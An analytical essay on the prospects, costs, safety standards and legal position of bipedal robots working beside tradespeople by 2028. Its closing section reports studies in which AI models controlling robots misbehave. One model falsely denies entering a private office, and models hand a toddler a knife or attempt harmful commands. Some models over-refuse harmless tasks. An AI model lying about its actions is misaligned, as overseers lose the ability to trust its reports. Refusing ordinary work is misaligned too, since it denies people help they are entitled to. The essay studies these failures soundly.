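It is risky to infer how well a robot will do one task from how well it does a similar one. In one trial, general-purpose models stacked bowls fairly reliably but almost never stood a bottle upright, though a sensible person would probably have guessed that the two tasks were about equally hard. Small changes in the surroundings can matter just as much. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but not on one rough, high-friction carpet. Some of Agility Robotics'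 older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually shifted out of place.

Errors of this kind would mostly make robots look better than they are, since makers are more likely to publish a successful demonstration than a failed one. The ratings could also be too low, because the best models have improved since September. In late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for nine general-purpose models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, the small biped that Tilbury Douglas uses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 46, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

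The details still fit Anthropic's picture of robots that move well but handle objects badly. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack, and they never got any laundry into a washing machine. When the robot did lift a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms instead of using its fingers. Seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the testers had told them the dishes were fragile. An electrician could perhaps use a robot like this to carry in boxes, but not unpackaged light fittings.

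Anthropic estimates that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the E0 share would fall by less than one percentage point by April 2028. However, for most of those 50 years, robots couldn't learn from large, varied datasets. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model. Progress in the next two years could easily be several times faster than the 50-year average, though even then most E0 work would stay at E0.

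### What a robot costs for a year

The researchers estimated the annual cost of having a robot do as much work as one person. They counted purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, as 中村 explains, and kept wages and the content of jobs fixed.

Packing by hand is one of the few jobs where a robot costs less than a person. According to El Español, a robot costs $45,400 a year and a person $49,000, a saving of $3,600, or about 7%. The saving is small even though packing suits robots unusually well, since they can do 97% of the work. For welding, cleaning and dishwashing, robots cost between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as people.

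Welding is a surprising entry on that list, because factories have used welding robots for decades. But 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that replacing a welder also requires machines that can move large parts, climb ladders and check the quality of the work, which brings the cost to about five times a person's. Cleaning robots are often slower than people and can do only some of the steps.

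Few jobs are close to being cheaper to do with robots than with people. A further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the share of working hours in which robots are cheaper from 0.3% to only 0.8%. If prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as Anthropic assumes, the share would take 40 years to reach 10%. Robots would then cost about 30% of what they do now, which implies that for roughly nine tenths of work, a robot now costs more than 3.4 times as much as a person or can't do the job at all.

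### Why a cheap body doesn't make a cheap worker

The time until a robot costs no more than a person depends heavily on the assumption that robot costs fall by 3% a year. If a robot costs *k* times as much as a person, and its cost falls by a fraction *r* each year while wages stay the same, the two costs become equal after ln(*k*) / −ln(1 − *r*) years. If the robot costs five times as much, that takes about 53 years at 3% a year.

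Humanoid bodies have become cheaper much faster than that. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti recalls paying about $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and says an equivalent one from a big Chinese maker now costs around $50,000.

| Price trend | Fall per year | Cheaper by April 2028 | Time to close a fivefold gap |
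|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assumption | 3% | 5% | 53 years |
| Righetti's comparison | 14% | 21% | 11 years |
| Unitree's average price | 47% | 63% | 2.5 years |

The fall in Unitree's average price probably exaggerates how quickly any one robot got cheaper. Its bestseller is now the small G1, and selling more small robots lowers the average even if no price changes. Righetti's comparison of equivalent machines is fairer, and it still shows prices falling nearly five times as fast as Anthropic assumes.

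But the last column applies only if the total cost of the work falls as fast as the price of the body. Suppose a system costs five times as much as a person, and the body accounts for 40% of that. Even with a free body, the system would cost three times as much as the person. Somebody would still have to install it, teach it the job, repair it and step in when it failed. Sartor and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the cost and time of putting a robot to work are major barriers compared with the price of the hardware. They think AI that copes with new tasks could reduce these costs too. That would make Clark's forecast more likely to come true than another cheap biped would.

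The AI can cost more than the robot's body, though better control software can cut the AI charge sharply without a better model. Laurente-Ticong reports a Robocurve experiment in which one of OpenAI's Astra models had to use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average AI charge of $164.34 per attempt. New control software let the same model send several commands without waiting for another reply each time. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, the average charge fell to $12.72, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

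This thirteenfold saving came in one step, without any change to the arms. But the AI is still expensive. At $12.72 a task, 50 tasks a day would cost $636, and after 80 working days the total would exceed the $50,000 price of Righetti's robot. A vision-language-action model running on the robot's own computer would avoid most of these charges, but it might need more training for each kind of job.

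### What a helper would have to save

Anthropic's cost model estimates the cost of replacing a worker, whereas Clark predicted that robots would work with tradespeople. The difference is large for welding, where the surrounding work makes the robot so expensive. If a human welder keeps doing the ladder work and inspection, nobody has to automate them. An electrician's robot would do some of the fetching and holding while the human did the skilled work, so the skilled work wouldn't need to be automated either. The robot would only have to save electrician time worth more than the robot costs.

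To break even, a robot must save enough of an electrician's time each day to cover its daily cost. Suppose an electrical firm buys a $50,000 biped that lasts four years, or $12,500 a year. Repairs, spare batteries and insurance cost another $7,500 a year, and AI processing and occasional remote help cost $10,000, for a total of $30,000. If the firm uses the robot 200 days a year, it costs $150 a day. If an hour of the electrician's time costs the firm $50, including taxes and insurance, the robot must save three hours a day.

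These numbers are invented, except for the price of the robot, and some are generous. The AI budget is $50 a day, or $1 a task for 50 tasks, so the charge per task would have to fall by a further factor of about 13 from Robocurve's figure. The calculation also assumes that nobody has to stand by the robot.

Three hours is more than a third of an eight-hour day. By the earlier calculation about faults, a robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps saves an electrician about 20 minutes on a 50-step job, so it would have to help with nine such jobs a day to save three hours. Unloading it from the van and explaining the work would also use up some of the time saved.

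The answer changes a good deal with the cost of the robot and the value of the time:

| Yearly cost of the robot | Time to save per day at $50 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| $30,000 | 3 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| $45,400, as for packing | 4 hours 32 minutes | 2 hours 16 minutes |

The $100 column is for a firm that has more work than it can accept. Each hour the robot saves lets the electrician do another hour of paid work, so that hour is worth closer to what customers pay than to the electrician's wage. For such a firm, a cheap robot that saved 45 minutes a day would be worth having. Saving that much time seems possible for carrying and clearing up on a big job, but unlikely on a short visit to replace two sockets.

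Sharing a robot among several workers would help more than a lower price. On a large site, a robot could reach the three hours by saving six electricians half an hour each. It could carry cable, boxes and fittings from the store to wherever people were working. The contractor could also keep its routes clear, so that it would have to handle only an E2 environment rather than E3. The economics therefore favour a new office or a data centre over an occupied house, even though the case for legs is stronger in the house.

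### Whether a shortage of tradespeople would help

Robots are easier to justify where wages are higher, and tradespeople earn more than workers in most of the jobs that robots can do now. People in jobs highly exposed to robots earn an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 in unexposed jobs, according to El Español. A robot that saves an hour of a skilled electrician's time can therefore cost more than one that saves an hour of packing and still pay for itself.

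Demand for tradespeople also looks strong. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that the American government projects a growing need for electricians through 2035, and that plumbers are near the bottom of several rankings of exposure to AI. Britain's construction industry also expects a shortage of workers. These forecasts are weak evidence of how much an individual firm would pay for help, but they make the $100 column more realistic than it would be in a slump.

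Anthropic's model of the American economy to 2030, published in September, points in the same direction. Electricians gain and office workers lose in every scenario Anthropic ran, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026). However, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* notes that the model leaves out a future in which highly capable robots do much of today's physical work. The electricians' gains are partly a result of that omission, and the model can't show what would happen to their pay if Clark's robots arrived in large numbers.

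A shortage may increase demand for robots less than one might expect, because an electrician who wants help can also hire an apprentice. At $25 an hour, an apprentice would cost $40,000 for 200 eight-hour days, $10,000 more than the robot in the example. But the apprentice can feed cable through a joist, talk to the customer and drive to the supplier for a missing part, and will eventually become an electrician. If an apprentice is available, the robot has to be better value than a person, which is much closer to the comparison Anthropic made. Firms are most likely to use robots where they can't find apprentices, or where the work is so dull and heavy that apprentices leave.

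The first customers might not have to pay the full cost. Robot makers want recordings of trade work, and HUMXN already pays about $20 for an approved hour of film. If six hours of recordings a day were worth the same rate to a robot's maker, they would cover $120 of the $150 daily cost in the example. The maker could then rent the robot out for $30 a day while it collected the data. This could put a few dozen bipeds on sites by April 2028 without changing Anthropic's 0.3%, but it wouldn't show that contractors think a robot is worth $150 a day.

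On wider use, 최 quotes an Anthropic representative who expects physical automation to come first in transport and logistics, where robots are already in use. That is a reasonable reading of the study, and it implies that the building trades would come much later. It doesn't rule out a small group of early users, because averages across 900 occupations reveal little about what one large contractor with a heavy workload and a tidy site might find worth paying for.

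## Safety of walking robots beside people

A contractor who thinks a bipedal robot is worth the money still has to be sure it won't hurt anyone. Clark predicted that these robots will work with tradespeople, which in a kitchen means working within arm's reach. If a robot holds a light fitting against the ceiling while an electrician nudges it into place, both are touching the fitting, so a fence can't separate them.

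A robot arm on a fixed base is fairly easy to make safe. Pressing the emergency stop cuts the power, and brakes lock the joints. Engineers call this immediate power cut a category 0 stop. A biped needs power to stay upright, so the same stop would make it fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

### The energy in a fall

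The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, that is 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules, the same energy as a 25 kg bag of plaster after falling 1.9 metres. If the robot topples like a stiff pole 1.6 metres tall, its head hits the floor at about 25 kilometres an hour. From a slight lean, the fall takes little more than a second, which gives somebody halfway up a ladder little time to get out of the way.

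The floor would usually absorb most of the energy. If a tenth of it went into the electrician's shoulder, and padding and flesh gave way by two centimetres, the average force would be about 2,350 newtons, roughly the weight of 240 kg. Figure 03 has foam-padded limbs, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, and thicker foam lowers the force by spreading the impact over a longer distance. Making the robot lighter helps more. Tilbury Douglas's 35 kg patrol robot, Douglas, would release only about 200 joules in a fall, because it is both short and light. Agility Robotics' new biped, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and would release at least 1,000 joules.

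Strength is a danger even if the robot never falls. Hindustan Times points out that a robot strong enough for hard physical labour is probably a risk to the people near it. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, so its arms can exert at least 220 newtons and could push a person against a wall with that force. Software can limit the force, but only if it detects the person in time. A biped also has to step or swing its arms quickly to recover from a stumble, and it could hit someone as it does so.

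### Stopping without falling

Agility Robotics' third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Agility later put a separate safety computer inside Digit and gave the robot a category 1 stop. As heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, then cuts the power.

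A category 1 stop works well if a person walks too close or the main software makes a bad decision. It helps less if a leg motor fails or the battery cuts out, because the robot needs working legs to sit down.

The standard ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability required of such a safety function on a scale from a to e. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* applies this scale to falls. The article also appears on the blog of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms that compete with humanoids. The required level depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. A heavy biped that works beside an electrician all day in a narrow hallway would probably need level d or e. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

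No maker of bipeds can show from experience alone that its robots meet level d. Agility's earlier robots have run for more than 65,000 hours, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*. Even if none of them had ever fallen dangerously, that record would only establish, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one dangerous fall per 22,000 hours. Agility would need about three million hours without a dangerous fall to demonstrate level d this way. Makers of ordinary machines instead calculate the failure rate from tested components, but nobody has comparable data for a neural network that learned to balance by trial and error.

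### The standard for robots that balance

Engineers are writing an international safety standard for walking robots, ISO 25785-1. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't cover these robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industrial workplaces.

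The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the new category as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

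The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A fenced building site probably qualifies, but an occupied house doesn't. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are fully controlled by a human operator. A fully teleoperated biped could therefore satisfy the pilot reading of Clark's forecast without being covered by the standard.

ISO has not published the detailed requirements. According to its summary, the standard will cover all significant hazards, both in normal use and in misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company helping to write the standard, says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. For example, a rule might require a robot to come to rest without endangering anyone nearby, but let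 the maker choose whether it kneels, sits or locks its knees. ISO will separately develop a second part on fitting the robot to a particular job, which would be more useful to a contractor.

The first part had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026 and doesn't seem to have moved further since. It still needs a wider round of comments and votes, then final approval. Franklin said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. Novanta puts publication in July 2028, three years after July 2025. Even if it stays on schedule, the standard will come out one to three months after Clark's date. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as a planned European standard too.

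This doesn't prevent anyone from using a biped earlier, because standards are voluntary. Their main effect is commercial. Franklin points out that makers have to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification. Until then, each contractor and insurer has to decide largely from scratch whether a robot is safe enough, which is possible for a pilot but slow and expensive for a whole trade.

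Safety standards for robots in occupied houses are further behind. ISO is also revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, but the proposed version sets no limits and includes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and far fewer on standards.

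### What the law requires

The European Union's binding new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. A maker will then have to assess a robot's risks and meet the regulation's safety requirements before selling it in the EU with a CE mark. An independent body must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning that can change its own behaviour, which could affect a robot that learns to recognise people. The EU has also delayed some obligations of its separate AI Act to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026).

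British law puts most of the duty for safety on whoever runs the work. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, employers must protect their workers and anyone else their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. Other regulations require them to assess risks, choose suitable equipment and keep people away from dangerous moving parts. On a building site with several contractors, the principal contractor must also plan and coordinate the work so that one firm's robot doesn't injure another firm's workers.

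American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The federal safety agency, OSHA, has no rule specifically for bipedal robots, so industry standards help establish what a careful employer would do. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a three-part standard for industrial mobile robots. The third part, published in 2026, covers the user's duties. A technical report on robots that balance is in preparation.

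Workplace law does little for a customer's family in an American home, so a family member hurt by a robot would mostly have to sue. They might blame the robot's maker, the company behind its AI model or the electrician who brought it. A product liability lawyer argues in a Mondaq article that the easiest claim may be a failure to warn, for instance that a robot can't reliably tell a child from an adult. According to Legal 500, courts are also increasingly willing to treat robots rented out with software and support as products, so the injured person may not have to prove negligence. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt into national law a directive that extends this strict liability to software and AI. Damages can far exceed what a small firm could pay. In 2025 a Miami jury awarded $329 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software.

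### Working without a fence

None of these laws contains a simple test that a biped can pass. In practice, a contractor who wanted one to work unfenced beside tradespeople would have to convince an insurer, and perhaps later an inspector, of roughly the following:

| What the contractor must show | Convincing evidence | Nearest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people in time | Tests in dust, clutter and poor light | Digit 5, designed for warehouses |
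| It can stop without falling on anyone | Tests with a lost signal, a flat battery and a failed motor | Digit's category 1 stop |
| Its touch does no serious harm | Measured forces on the head, hands and chest | Figure 03's padding |
| The maker intended this use | Instructions and certificates that cover building work | Digit 5, for factories and warehouses |
| People know what to do if it fails | Training, and a plan for lifting it after a fall | Douglas's handler |

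No biped seems to have met all of these conditions for autonomous work within arm's reach of a tradesperson. Douglas works unfenced on a real site, but it is small, carries nothing and has a handler beside it with a stop button. Clubic reports that, according to Agility, Digit 4 passed an independent assessment against OSHA's safety norms on a customer's production line. However, Agility kept every robot it had deployed behind barriers.

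Digit 5 is supposed to work near people without a safety cage. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called it a milestone for the industry. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the robot's sensors scan for people, and a separate controller makes it avoid them, stop or sit down if they come too close. Sitting is sensible because a robot with a lower centre of mass has less energy to release if it falls.

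But Agility calls this "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space at a safe distance. So Digit 5 might help with the carrying that the repeated-work reading requires, such as bringing cable to a drop-off point while electricians work across the room. It couldn't help with the holding, because a robot that sits down whenever someone approaches can't hold a light fitting while an electrician fixes it in place.

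In August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first Digit v5 robots would reach customers in December 2026. A month later, Agility expected early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, for manufacturing, warehouses and distribution. General availability at the end of 2027 would leave a building contractor about four months to buy a robot and put it to work before Clark's date.

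Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, a period ending in April 2028, but thought the safety standards were nowhere near ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from their failures. iMerit benefits from demand for data, but the comparison is reasonable, and a walking robot, unlike a car, can fall over when it stops.

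### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, a leading robot maker, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

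Gruendel says he warned Brett Adcock, the chief executive, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that one malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel also claims that, in the month it closed a large funding round, Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial.

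Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance, and that his allegations were false and it would discredit them in court. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. The claim about strength is plausible for any robot that can do heavy work. It wouldn't by itself show that Figure was careless. The more important claim is that Figure weakened its safety plan, and the court would need the company's internal documents to judge that.

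### Errors of judgement

A robot can stay upright, move gently and still do something dangerous because its AI model has misjudged the situation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested for this in the five latest generally available Claude models. For each of six everyday scenes, they had every model respond to a written description and also control a simulated robot in the same situation.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say the models did worse because they often failed to understand their environment. A written question makes the danger obvious by mentioning the toddler and the knife together. A model controlling a robot has to notice both in its surroundings and connect them while finding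 and carrying things.

Misunderstanding explains another result less fully. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. If a robot doing building work nicked a cable and similarly denied it, the electrician might close up the wall with the damage inside.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenes to bring out failures, and they warn against reading these numbers as real-world rates. The comparison between text and robot is more informative because it shows that a model's good answers in chat are weak evidence that it will be safe when controlling a robot.

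*SayDo* (2026) found the same gap in open-weight models, which anyone can download, but suggests a different cause. The models it tested mostly noticed the hazard but sometimes acted anyway, perhaps because their safety training had covered conversations much better than robot control. Better vision would help a model that overlooks the toddler, but a model that sees the toddler and still hands over the knife needs safety training in controlling a robot, or a separate program that checks its commands. *SayDo* also found signs that GPT models, and to a lesser degree Claude Fable 5.2, were too cautious in some harmless scenes. An electrician would soon stop using a robot that refused to pass a knife to an adult.

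Tests with real robot arms have produced equally worrying results. In September the testing company Robocurve asked models to do five dangerous things, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll, while GPT-6 Astra refused none. On the other four tasks, the two models attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials. Even if an electrician wouldn't give a robot such orders, a bored teenager in the house might. Astra completed 60 of its 97 attempts and Fable 34 of 80, so clumsiness still prevents some of the harm, but that protection will disappear as the models get better at controlling robots.

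The best models also misjudge many ordinary hazards. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow events over time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, made a completely correct decision in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of those that follow events over time.

A robot helper that does 50 tasks a day for 200 days a year does 10,000 tasks. If it made one dangerous misjudgement in that time, its rate of dangerous errors would still be more than 600 times the limit for safety level d. A controller like Digit 5's might not prevent such an error, because a robot can bring someone the wrong object while moving slowly and stopping at a safe distance.

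*SayDo* proposes a monitor that checks each action, such as pouring or placing something, against records of what is in the scene. A contractor can also reduce the risk by fencing the site to keep toddlers out and restricting the robot to carrying closed boxes along a marked route. But an electrician in an occupied house can't control who walks into the kitchen, and needs the robot to handle whatever the job requires, including knives.
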